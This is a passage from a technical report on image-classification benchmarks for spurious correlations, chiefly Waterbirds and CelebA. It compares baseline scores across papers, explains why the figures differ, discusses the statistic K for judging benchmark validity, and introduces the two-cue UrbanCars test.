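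Some of Qwen3-VL's errors may come from disputable labels. Waterbirds labels five species of kingfisher as landbirds, and these should account for about 3% of the landbird test pictures. A model that reasonably calls a kingfisher a waterbird is marked wrong. The misfiled landbirds can lower a zero-shot model's score in their group by up to seven points, since it has had no chance to learn those labels. Together these problems are far too small to explain a score of 70.6%, but they would distort a comparison between two models that both scored above 90%.

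### Whether the tests find CLIP's own shortcuts

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) argues that tests built around ImageNet's biases do not detect CLIP's. If researchers choose images because ImageNet-trained networks fail on them, a model trained on different data may do well simply because it has different weaknesses.

Yang and colleagues' work supports this concern. Their CLIP didn't use gender to judge hair colour, but a ResNet-50 version of it did use babies to recognize baby pacifiers and was less accurate when no baby was in the picture. A good CelebA score would have given no warning of this. To find such cases, they ran an object detector over the images and compared CLIP's accuracy with and without each detected object:

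difference = accuracy when the object is present − accuracy when it is absent

A large difference marks a possible shortcut, and a person then has to judge whether it is one. For example, yellow paint makes taxis easier to recognize, but in some cities it is arguably part of what people mean by a taxi.

The argument applies only partly to Waterbirds and the hair-colour task, because their misleading correlations don't come from ImageNet. The Waterbirds correlation comes from how Sagawa and colleagues paired birds with backgrounds, and the hair-colour correlation comes from the celebrities in CelebA. A network trained on these images can learn the correlation whatever its pretraining. The argument is much stronger for a zero-shot model, which may never have had a reason to learn the one shortcut the test checks for.

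Choosing pictures on which CLIP fails would create the opposite problem. ImageNet-trained networks might do better on them because the pictures were chosen for CLIP's weaknesses, so the result wouldn't show which kind of model relies less on shortcuts in general. It is fairer to look for each model's own shortcuts first and then test every model on all of them.

### Which strong models the tests can still separate

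By 2022, strong pretrained networks with a retrained last layer had left almost no room for improvement on Waterbirds. The best network made at most 18 mistakes on waterbirds on land, and another network would need a net gain of at least six correct images to show a significant improvement in a paired test. Worse, a network that correctly recognized the landbirds mislabeled as waterbirds would get a lower score. CelebA has only slightly more room, since the best worst-group accuracy is 92.2%, which leaves at most 14 errors among the blond men.

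The tests still separate models under harder conditions. When Roder and Schweighofer left the rare groups out of training, DFR fell from 90.7% to 15.1%, far below background swapping with the same ResNet-50. Zero-shot models' scores also differ widely, although they depend on prompt wording as well as on the background. On CelebA, the best of Izmailov and colleagues' 78 ERM networks reached a worst-group accuracy of only 51% before retraining, so the hair-colour task could still show where ordinary training fails, even with backbones that had nearly solved the bird test.

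## Comparing results from different papers

Papers that introduce a new method for these tests usually report its scores beside those of ERM, group DRO, JTT and DFR. The scores for each of these older methods differ widely from paper to paper, though they should be about the same. Where they agree, one paper has often copied them from another.

Nine papers from 2023 to 2026 show the range of results, and five of them have not appeared earlier in this report. In *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduce PDE, which starts training on a small set with groups of equal size and then adds the other images a few at a time. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduce SubpopBench, which runs 20 methods under one set of rules. In *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, Ghaznavi,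 Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023) retrain the last layer on images chosen by their loss. In *HSFM*, Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026) retrain the last layer on features adjusted to reduce errors on the hardest images. The fifth paper is *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025).

In each cell below, the first figure is worst-group accuracy and the second, if given, is average accuracy. An asterisk marks figures that a paper took from earlier work or that match earlier work to the last digit. A question mark means the origin is unclear. The SubpopBench figures are for tests with group labels available.

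| Waterbirds | Year | ERM | Group DRO | JTT | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 2023 | 70.0 / 97.1 | 86.7 / 93.2 | 86.7 / 93.3* | 92.9 / 94.2* |
| Yang and colleagues | 2023 | 69.1 / 84.1 | 78.6 / 88.8 | 72.0 | 91.0 |
| Ghaznavi and colleagues | 2023 | 71.3 / 85.6 | – | – | 88.8 / 92.5 |
| *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* | 2025 | 74.9 / 98.1? | 91.4* | 86.7 / 93.3* | 92.9 / 94.2* |
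| Ye and colleagues | 2025 | 72.6 / 97.3* | – | 86.7 / 93.3* | 92.9 / 94.2* |
| *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* | 2025 | – | 87.2 / 93.2 | 86.4 / 89.5 | – |
| Garg and colleagues | 2026 | 63.3 / 97.3* | 90.7 / 92.7* | 86.7 / 93.3* | 92.1 / 96.7* |
| Yazdan Parast and colleagues | 2026 | 74.6 / 90.2 | 91.4 / 93.5* | 86.7 / 93.3* | 92.3 / 93.3* |
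| Roder and Schweighofer | 2026 | 74.9 / 93.6 | 82.2 | – | 90.7 |

| CelebA | Year | ERM | Group DRO | JTT | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 2023 | 45.0 / 94.8 | 86.3 / 92.9 | 81.1 / 88.0* | 88.3 / 91.3* |
| Yang and colleagues | 2023 | 62.6 / 95.1 | 89.0 / 91.4 | 70.0 | 90.4 |
| Ghaznavi and colleagues | 2023 | 57.2 / 93.3 | – | – | 76.1 / 91.8 |
| *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* | 2025 | 46.9 / 95.3? | – | 81.1 / 88.0* | 88.3 / 91.3* |
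| Ye and colleagues | 2025 | 47.2 / 95.6* | – | 81.1 / 88.0* | 88.3 / 91.3* |
| Garg and colleagues | 2026 | 40.3 / 95.7* | 89.3 / 92.8* | 81.1 / 88.0* | 86.9 / 91.1* |
| Yazdan Parast and colleagues | 2026 | 30.6 / 95.8 | 88.9 / 92.9* | 81.1 / 88.0* | 88.3 / 91.3* |

The spread for each method is:

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
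|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3–74.9 | 84.1–98.1 | 30.6–62.6 | 93.3–95.8 |
| Group DRO | 78.6–91.4 | 88.8–93.5 | 86.3–89.3 | 91.4–92.9 |
| JTT | 72.0–86.7 | 89.5–93.3 | 70.0–81.1 | 88.0 |
| DFR | 88.8–92.9 | 92.5–96.7 | 76.1–90.4 | 91.1–91.8 |

Sampling error could easily explain group DRO's three-point spread on CelebA. It could not easily explain the other ranges, several of which are wider than the improvements reported for new methods.

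### Copied baselines

Five of the seven papers with a JTT score on Waterbirds report 86.7%, but all five figures come from the original JTT paper, so they count as one result. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* reports 86.4%. This figure seems to come from a separate run, so it is better evidence for the original score than the five copies are.

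Figures can also change when one paper repeats another's results. DFR's worst-group/average accuracy on Waterbirds appears as 92.9/94.2, 92.3/93.3 and 92.1/96.7 in papers that credit the same work by Kirichenko and colleagues. Ye and colleagues print the usual means for DFR but different standard deviations (0.9 instead of 0.2 for the worst group). They also give the gap between average and worst-group accuracy as 2.5 points, although their own figures differ by 1.3.

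Whether a paper copies or reruns a baseline can decide which method wins. PDE scored 90.3% on Waterbirds, 3.6 points above group DRO as Deng and colleagues ran it, but 1.1 points below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported for group DRO after a wider search over settings. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* lists the same PDE score alongside SubpopBench's 78.6% for group DRO, which makes PDE's lead 11.7 points.

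Copying results from another paper is reasonable when the conditions match, and it saves a lot of computing. Garg and colleagues mark every copied cell in their table, and Deng and colleagues list which methods they ran themselves. Both practices let a reader look up the original conditions.

### What causes the other differences

**The type of average** explains most of the 14-point range in ERM's average accuracy on Waterbirds. The figures near 97% are adjusted averages, and the 84.1% from SubpopBench is about what a raw average would be for such a network. Yazdan Parast and colleagues seem to mix the two types in one column. Their own ERM average of 90.2% is too low to be an adjusted average, but the 93.5% they copied for group DRO is an adjusted average.

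**Model selection and class balancing** explain part of the variation in ERM's results on CelebA. In SubpopBench, ERM scored 62.6% when Yang and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy and 57.6% when they used worst-class accuracy. Ghaznavi and colleagues describe their ERM training as class-balanced, which should improve accuracy on blond men and may explain why their result of 57.2% is about ten points above most other ERM results.

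The 30.6% from Yazdan Parast and colleagues is harder to explain. Their CelebA training set has equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, which should make their ERM score higher than usual, but it is the lowest in the table. Their average accuracy is typical of a network trained on the full, unbalanced set. Perhaps they trained the ERM network on different data from the rest of the experiment, or used unusual settings.

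**Learning rate and penalty** matter most for group DRO. Deng and colleagues ran it on Waterbirds with two combinations:

| Learning rate | Penalty on large weights | Worst group | Average | Passes before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1 | 86.7% | 93.2% | 92 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 77.3% | 97.1% | 15 |

They suggest that fast training fails because batches with equal groups repeat the rare images so often. The network soon fits those images and then learns mostly from the large groups, whose images it has barely seen. SubpopBench's 78.6% is close to the score for the second combination, so its search may have missed the slow training that group DRO needs.

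**The images used for retraining** matter most for DFR. Deng and colleagues list two CelebA scores for DFR, 88.3% with the last layer retrained on validation images and 80.7% with it retrained on training images. Ghaznavi and colleagues set aside part of the data with the same mix of groups as the training set, so their 76.1% is more comparable to the 80.7%.

Results also depend on how DFR balances the groups. With a Swin transformer, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that worst-group accuracy differed greatly between discarding images from large groups, repeating images from small ones, and weighting the losses.

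Such differences can reverse a ranking. DFR beats group DRO in every row of the Waterbirds table that has both, but Delzer and Bender found group DRO ahead on most of their datasets. They compared the average over groups instead of the worst group, and they had very few rare images. Group DRO could also learn from their whole training set, while DFR used only a small part.

The backbone explains little of the spread, since most of these papers report using the same ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. It matters a lot when comparing with results outside the table. When Yazdan Parast and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with a ConvNeXt, their ERM score on Waterbirds rose from 74.6% to 82.7%. Image size can also matter, as with the transformers that Ghosal and colleagues trained on enlarged images.

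### Different datasets under the same name

Yazdan Parast and colleagues used two altered versions of CelebA. For their main results, they cut the number of non-blond people in the training set to match the number of blond people. For a second experiment, with a CLIP backbone, they made a small version called CelebA* in which both non-blond women and blond men are rare.

Yang and colleagues have a useful measure of how closely the label *Y* and the spurious attribute *A* go together:

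strength = 2 × *I*(*A*; *Y*) / [*H*(*A*) + *H*(*Y*)]

Here *H* is entropy, which measures how uncertain a value is, and *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one value reduces uncertainty about the other. The result is 0 if the attribute reveals nothing about the label and 1 if it determines the label. Applying the formula to the training counts gives the last row:

| Training group | Standard CelebA | Class-balanced version | CelebA* |
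|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 12,426 | 100 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 11,841 | 5,000 |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | 22,880 | 5,000 |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | 1,387 | 100 |
| Total | 162,770 | 48,534 | 10,200 |
| Correct when guessing from gender alone | 55% | 72% | 98% |
| Strength of the link | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.86 |

The strength of the link in Waterbirds is 0.67, so CelebA* is closer to Waterbirds than to the usual hair-colour task. The CelebA* test set has 100 images per group, so one image changes a group's accuracy by one percentage point. The class-balanced version keeps the official test set, and its scores look just like ordinary CelebA scores in a table.

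Ghaznavi and colleagues changed the strength of the correlation on purpose. They rebuilt both datasets at six levels and compared ERM and DFR with their own method, LFR. These are worst-group accuracies, in percent:

| Correlation | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DFR | Waterbirds, LFR | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, DFR | CelebA, LFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.4 | 91.6 | 79.7 | 62.2 | 74.5 | 83.9 |
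| 80% | 83.4 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 62.2 | 77.4 | 86.7 |
| 90% | 76.4 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 61.1 | 77.2 | 85.4 |
| 95% | 71.3 | 88.8 | 86.9 | 57.2 | 76.1 | 79.4 |
| 99% | 48.7 | 83.8 | 85.3 | 45.6 | 80.6 | 84.6 |
| 100% | 30.3 | 83.3 | 86.3 | 40.0 | 74.4 | 82.8 |

On Waterbirds, LFR scores lower than ERM at the 70% level but 56 points higher at the 100% level. A paper that reported only one of these levels could make LFR look harmful or excellent. The smaller differences in the CelebA columns deserve less trust. All six ERM scores there correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 180, which suggests a single training run at each level.

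Even "100%" has more than one meaning. Three papers removed the rare groups from the Waterbirds training set, with these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* | Ghaznavi and colleagues | Roder and Schweighofer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 30.3 | 33.4 |
| Group DRO | 56.5 | – | 27.6 |
| JTT | 61.3 | – | – |
| DFR | – | 83.3 | 15.1 |

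DFR's two scores differ by 68 points. Ghaznavi and colleagues kept the correlation at 95% in the images they used to retrain the last layer, so those images still included some birds from the rare groups. Roder and Schweighofer's presumably included none. The two scores for group DRO may differ because Roder and Schweighofer chose networks by average accuracy.

Other changes are easier to miss. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests methods on one version of Waterbirds with a different mix of species in the minority group and on another with corrected labels. Most existing methods lost notable worst-group accuracy when the species changed. Ye and colleagues select models on only half of the validation set, so their "validation accuracy" is measured with about 66 waterbirds on land instead of 133.

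### SubpopBench

Yang and colleagues built SubpopBench to remove many of these differences. It covers 12 datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, four other image datasets, two text datasets, three sets of chest X-rays and one of clinical notes. It also covers 20 methods, including ERM, group DRO, JTT, DFR and many ways of balancing classes or groups. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 networks in total.

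Each method goes through the same steps on each dataset:

1. Try 16 random combinations of settings.
2. Choose the best combination by its validation score.
3. Train again with three random seeds.
4. Report the mean and standard deviation of the test scores.

The whole procedure runs under three assumptions: that group labels are available in training and validation, only in validation, or in neither. The selection score is worst-group accuracy, or worst-class accuracy when there are no group labels. Methods that need groups then treat each class as a group. These are the worst-group accuracies, in percent, with group labels in both sets and in neither:

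| Method | Waterbirds, both | Waterbirds, neither | CelebA, both | CelebA, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 69.1 | 62.6 | 57.6 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 | 73.1 | 89.0 | 68.3 |
| JTT | 72.0 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 48.3 |
| DFR | 91.0 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 73.7 |
| Resampling | 77.7 | 70.0 | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| Reweighting | 86.9 | 71.9 | 89.7 | 69.6 |

Without group labels, "group DRO" is a method for balancing classes, so its 68.3% on CelebA is weak evidence of how well ordinary group DRO works. Reweighting's 89.7% almost certainly depended on group labels too, because it fell by 20 points without them. DFR lost only two points on Waterbirds, probably because it retrains on validation images, whose backgrounds are already balanced.

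The benchmark's main finding is that methods beat ERM consistently only when the difficulty was a spurious correlation or a rare class. They gave little improvement when one kind of image was simply rarer than another, and none when the test contained kinds of image missing from training.

Methods that retrain the last layer did best overall. Without group labels, DFR averaged 66.2% over all 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for ERM. When Yang and colleagues balanced only the training of the last layer, worst-group accuracy on datasets with spurious correlations rose by 8.1%, whereas balancing only the training of the features lowered it by 0.3%. This agrees with what Izmailov and colleagues had found.

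They also recommend using worst-class accuracy to choose a stopping point when group labels are unavailable. On average over six datasets, this gave results 1.8 points worse than the best possible choice, while using overall accuracy gave results 15.0 points worse. On CelebA, the gaps were larger, at 5.0 and 18.6 points. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) likewise found a significant drop on CelebA with worst-class accuracy and a smaller one on Waterbirds.

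The last finding is that networks with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case *precision*. For this task, precision is the share of people a network calls blond who really are blond. Suppose one network finds 81 of the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set and wrongly calls 38 other men blond. Its precision among men is 68%. A second network finds 162 of the blond men but wrongly calls 603 other men blond. Its accuracy on blond men is twice as high, but its precision among men is 21%.

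### What a common protocol leaves open

Equal search budgets don't guarantee equally good tuning. If 5% of the possible combinations of settings suit a method, 16 random tries have a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of missing them all. If 10% suit it, the chance is 19%. This puts methods that work only with unusual settings, such as group DRO on Waterbirds, at a disadvantage. One could call that a fair penalty for being hard to tune, but the 78.6% result then shows what a modest search finds rather than the 91.4% the method can reach.

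Using the same rules for every method also doesn't fix flaws in the test data. SubpopBench uses CelebA's official test split, which has only 180 blond men, and its version of Waterbirds probably includes the mislabeled landbirds. With only three seeds, its results are also very noisy, and ERM's score on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 4.7 points.

Later papers can lose the benefit of the protocol when they mix SubpopBench scores with others. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* takes its scores for ERM and group DRO from SubpopBench, but takes those for two newer methods from the papers that introduced them, which used different rules. It claims the highest worst-group accuracy on both tests, though one of the two newer methods has the same score on CelebA, 91.4%.

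*Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* appears to follow SubpopBench and compares its method with the three best methods there on each dataset. However, it states that when group labels were available, settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy on the *test* set, whereas SubpopBench uses the validation set. The statement may be a mistake, but if it is accurate, the new method's scores are too high compared with those taken from SubpopBench.

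### Testing one claim of improvement

Yazdan Parast and colleagues claim that their method, HSFM, has the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and beats every method on CelebA that doesn't train with group labels. These are the relevant worst-group accuracies in their table:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 92.3 ± 0.2 | 88.3 ± 1.1 |
| DDB, which adds generated images | 93.0 ± 0.1 | 85.8 ± 1.4 |
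| HSFM | 93.1 ± 0.1 | 89.2 ± 0.2 |

The Waterbirds claim is very weak. If the worst group is waterbirds on land, the lead over DDB amounts to less than one bird. The lead over DFR shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.2 if we use the 92.9% that other papers report for DFR. These scores are also high enough that the mislabelled landbirds start to matter.

On CelebA, the methods may not have been trained on the same images. HSFM was trained on the class-balanced version, which has 48,534 images. Yazdan Parast and colleagues say they copied most of the other scores from a paper with the same setup. But the group DRO score is identical to the one from Sagawa and colleagues' wider search over settings, and the JTT score is identical to the one in the JTT paper, and both of those came from the full CelebA training set. DFR's row also matches the one that Deng and colleagues reuse. The mismatch may matter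 little for DFR, because it retrains on validation images that are the same in both versions, but it could matter more for group DRO and JTT, which train the whole network.

The differences on CelebA are small as well. If blond men are the worst group, HSFM correctly classifies between one and two more of their photographs than DFR, and about six more than DDB. The ± 0.2 covers only variation between three training runs, and the sampling error for 180 photographs is more than ten times as large.

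The claim that HSFM beats every method that trains without group labels also depends on which methods are in the table. The HSFM comparison omits Correct-n-Contrast, which, like HSFM, uses group labels only for model selection. Ye and colleagues and Garg and colleagues list its CelebA result as 88.8 ± 0.9. HSFM's lead over it would be 0.4 points, which is equivalent to less than one photograph.

The results still support the narrower claim that HSFM improves worst-group accuracy. It raised this accuracy from 74.6% to 93.1% on Waterbirds and from 30.6% to 89.2% on CelebA, and none of these problems could account for gains of that size. HSFM also roughly matched DFR without using group labels to retrain the last layer, which is useful for someone who has few such labels. Showing that HSFM is better than DFR would require running both on the same version of CelebA and comparing their predictions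 image by image.

### What to check before comparing two scores

The first few checks come first because a mismatch there can make the comparison meaningless, whatever the later ones show.

1. **The data.** Compare the group counts in both papers with the standard ones. Standard training sets have 66,874 non-blond men in CelebA and 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. Check the test counts too, and whether either paper used corrected labels.
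2. **The origin of each score.** Find out whether the paper ran the method or copied the result. Trace a copied figure to the paper that first reported it, then repeat the first check there.
3. **The method behind the name.** "ERM" may include class balancing, "group DRO" may treat classes as groups, and "DFR" may retrain on training or validation images.
4. **The use of group labels.** *ProME* (2026) sorts the methods it compares by whether they use these labels in training, only in model selection, or not at all. If a paper doesn't do this, make the same list before reading its scores.
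5. **Model selection.** Look for the score that decided the settings and stopping point, and make sure it came from validation images. If a paper split the validation set, note how many images from the rarest group remained.
6. **The search.** Count the settings each method tried. For group DRO, check that they included a small learning rate with a strong penalty.
7. **The network.** Match the backbone, its pretraining data and the image size.
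8. **The average.** Work out whether it is adjusted, raw or balanced. The names can mislead, since Yang and colleagues use "adjusted accuracy" for an average with equal weight on every group.
9. **The margin of error.** Check whether the figure after ± describes repeated training or the size of the test set. Then convert the difference into pictures. A lead of fewer than six in the worst group can't pass the usual significance test, even when both networks classified the same images.

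## Deciding whether a high score means robustness

A method can beat its rivals on Waterbirds in a fair comparison and still do badly on another test. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in the published SubpopBench results, but the second lowest on NICO++, a dataset of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, rock or water. Across all the methods, scores on these two tests were negatively correlated, and even scores on Waterbirds and CelebA had only a mild positive correlation.

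The methods' scores were about equally spread out on both tests, with standard deviations of 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++, so a ceiling on Waterbirds scores is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement. Noise may explain some of it. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods under the same rules, the best on Waterbirds was LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of images, with 87.0%, so DFR must have scored at least four points below its earlier 91.0%. But results on the tests in WILDS, a separate collection of real-world datasets, also disagreed with one another, so the problem isn't confined to one set of runs.

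### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues argue that a benchmark for spurious correlations should meet three requirements:

- **Ordinary training must fail.** An ERM network should do much worse on some groups than on others. This can't be taken for granted, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that carefully tuned ERM matched the specialized methods on seven datasets for a related problem.
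- **The benchmark must tell methods apart.** If every method gets about the same worst-group accuracy, the scores can't help anyone choose.
- **Similar benchmarks must agree.** Two tests that measure the same thing should rank methods in much the same order, and tests that measure different things should agree less.

The first two are easy to check with standard deviations. The first uses the standard deviation across groups for an ERM network, and the second uses the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods. The third requires a way to decide which benchmarks are similar.

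### The statistic K

Bell and colleagues compare benchmarks by how much harder the misleading cue makes the task. They train one network by ERM and another with each image weighted by *n*/*n_g*, the size of the training set divided by the size of the image's group. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land then counts 62 times as much as a landbird on land. The second network gains little by relying on the background. They then calculate

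K = log [ likelihood of the worst group under the reweighted network / likelihood of the worst group under the ERM network ]

where the worst group comes from the test set and the likelihood is the probability that a network gives to the correct labels. Here is an invented worst group of three birds:

| Waterbird on land | Probability of "waterbird", ERM | Probability of "waterbird", reweighted | Ratio | Log of the ratio |
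|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelican | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| Gull | 0.20 | 0.70 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| Grebe | 0.05 | 0.60 | 12 | 2.48 |

The average of the logs is about 1.2. (The formula describes the whole group, which would mean adding the logs, but the sum over hundreds of images would be far larger than the published values, so those are presumably averages per image.) A K of 0 means reweighting made no difference, and a negative K means it made the worst group's labels less likely.

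K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for CelebA. If these are averages per image, the reweighted network typically gave the correct label 3.7 times as much probability as the ERM network did on Waterbirds, and 11 times as much on CelebA.

Yang and colleagues' measure of link strength puts the two tests in the opposite order, at 0.67 for Waterbirds and 0.11 for CelebA. It depends only on how often the cue and the label occur together, while K also depends on how easily a network can learn each of them. Bell and colleagues checked this by adding noise to Waterbirds images. Noise in the background lowered K, since the network could no longer use the scenery, and noise on the bird raised it. Mutual information, the basis of Yang and colleagues' measure, stayed the same both times.

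K was also stable under changes to the training. Replacing the reweighted network with one trained by group DRO gave almost the same values (a correlation of 0.97), and using other learning rates and batch sizes gave correlations above 0.9.

One weakness is that K depends on confidence as well as accuracy. If the ERM network in the example gave the grebe a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.05, it would still get one bird in three right, but K would double to about 2.5. Part of the difference between CelebA and Waterbirds may therefore come from how overconfident the networks were.

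### How the bird and hair-colour tests did

For each benchmark, Bell and colleagues calculated how well its scores correlated with those on every other benchmark, then plotted these correlations against the difference in K. If the third requirement holds, the correlation should fall as the difference grows. The last column shows how much it falls for each unit of K:

| Benchmark | K | Spread over groups, ERM | Spread over methods | Agreement slope |
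|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds (CUB birds on city or farm backgrounds) | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| ImageNetBG (ImageNet objects) | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
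| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Waterbirds and CelebA pass all three checks, and Waterbirds is tied for the steepest slope. According to the study, both benchmarks therefore measure something useful, but a ranking on either may not hold for a problem with a very different K.

Animals vs. Plants is a useful control for Waterbirds. Bell and colleagues gave it the same group sizes, but its attribute is the continent where each photograph was taken, which a network can hardly detect. Its K is 0.22, which suggests that unequal group sizes alone explain little of the 1.32 for Waterbirds. CelebA has no such control, and reweighting also corrects its shortage of blond people, so its K may partly reflect that correction.

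There are several reasons not to read too much into a pass:

- **K needs good group labels.** When Bell and colleagues flipped some of the labels at random, K became worse at detecting the correlation. Mislabelled "blond men" could distort CelebA's value in the same way.
- **The closest match for Waterbirds is a copy.** Citybirds comes from the same script with different backgrounds, so it presumably has the same landbirds filed as waterbirds. Agreement between the two can't reveal a flaw that they share.
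- **The slopes rest on few points.** Each line has only one point per other benchmark, and the paper gives no threshold for passing.
- **Agreement isn't truth.** Nearly all these tests use a known, labelled attribute, and the image tests all use a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They could agree with one another and still be a poor guide to a project that has neither.

Bell and colleagues also say, on ethical grounds, that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, because linking hair colour to a binary gender label reinforces ideas that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

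### Choosing the benchmark most like one's own problem

The usual way to choose a method is to take the one with the best average over many benchmarks. Bell and colleagues suggest calculating K for one's own dataset, finding the valid benchmark with the nearest K, and using the method that did best there. They tested this by treating each dataset in turn as the new problem. Group DRO had the best average over all benchmarks, and resampling had the best average over the valid ones. These are the worst-group accuracies, in percent:

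| New problem | Group DRO | Resampling | Best method on the closest benchmark | Closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.4 | CheXpert |
| CheXpert | 71.8 | 74.2 | 74.0 | Citybirds |
| Citybirds | 89.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 | Waterbirds |
| Coloured digits | 70.8 | 71.0 | 71.1 | Waterbirds |
| MetaShift | 75.9 | 80.0 | 72.3 | Coloured digits |
| NICO++ | 33.3 | 35.6 | 35.6 | MetaShift |
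| Waterbirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 | Citybirds |
| Dollar Street | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 | NICO++ |

The paper counts the closest benchmark as the best guide in five of the eight cases, but one of these is a tie on NICO++. Most of the gains are also tiny. On CelebA, the lead over group DRO is 0.2 points, equivalent to less than one photograph of a blond man. On MetaShift, the loss compared with resampling is 7.7 points, so always using resampling would have been half a point better on average. The evidence for leaving out invalid benchmarks is a little stronger, since resampling beat group DRO in six of the paper's nine comparisons.

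Dollar Street, the most realistic case, contains photographs of household objects from around the world. Earlier work had found that image classifiers do worse on photographs from non-Western regions. The recipe raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.6 points over group DRO. Dollar Street's low K may be more useful than that gain, because it suggests that spurious correlations aren't the main reason for the failures there and that methods designed to remove them may be the wrong remedy.

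Anyone who can calculate K already has group labels, and could instead try a few methods on their own validation set. Calculating K takes only two networks, whereas a full comparison takes hundreds. But when the closest benchmark is as poor a guide as it was for MetaShift, testing three or four candidates directly seems the better use of the labels.

### Two misleading cues at once

None of these checks shows whether a test with one known cue is too easy. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced a harder test called UrbanCars. The task is to classify a car as urban (such as a sedan or hatchback) or country (such as a truck or van). Each image shows a car pasted onto a street or rural scene with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training images, the background and the object each match the car's class 95% of the time, independently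 of each other.

The car, the background and the object make eight groups. *GRIT* (2025) gives the counts, which are the same for urban and country cars:

| Group | Training images per class | Test images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues match the car | 3,610 | 125 |
| Only the background is unusual | 190 | 125 |
| Only the object is unusual | 190 | 125 |
| Both are unusual | 10 | 125 |

With 125 test images in a group, each image accounts for 0.8 percentage points of that group's accuracy, so small differences in worst-group accuracy mean even less here than on CelebA.

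Li and colleagues trained group DRO with labels for both cues, for the background alone and for the object alone. They report each result as a drop from average accuracy (weighted to the training mix). Subtracting the drops gives these accuracies, in percent:

| Method | Average | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
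| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Last Layer Ensemble (their own) | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

When group DRO had only background labels, the network did better on unusual backgrounds but lost 17 points on unusual objects. With only object labels, the reverse happened. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, where hitting one mole brings up another. A tester who had labelled only the backgrounds would have seen a clear improvement and missed the new problem with objects.

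Methods that infer the groups had the same problem. Li and colleagues found that after one pass through the data, an ERM network's answers matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. JTT's result therefore depended on when its first network stopped training. Stopping after one pass made JTT better than ERM on unusual backgrounds and worse on unusual objects, while stopping after two did the opposite.

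Their own method trains several last layers, each on images altered in one way, such as with a swapped background or object. It then combines the layers' predictions according to which kind of alteration a new image resembles. It needs no group labels, but someone has to know both cues and be able to edit them. Its 90.8% is therefore weak evidence of robustness to cues that nobody has noticed.

Li and colleagues found similar effects in ordinary photographs, though the evidence is weaker. Many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a watermark, and adding one to the validation images cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training a last layer on pictures with altered textures increased the watermark's effect on the carton class from 30 to 36 points. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the increase amounts to three pictures.

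### Why the other cue can get stronger

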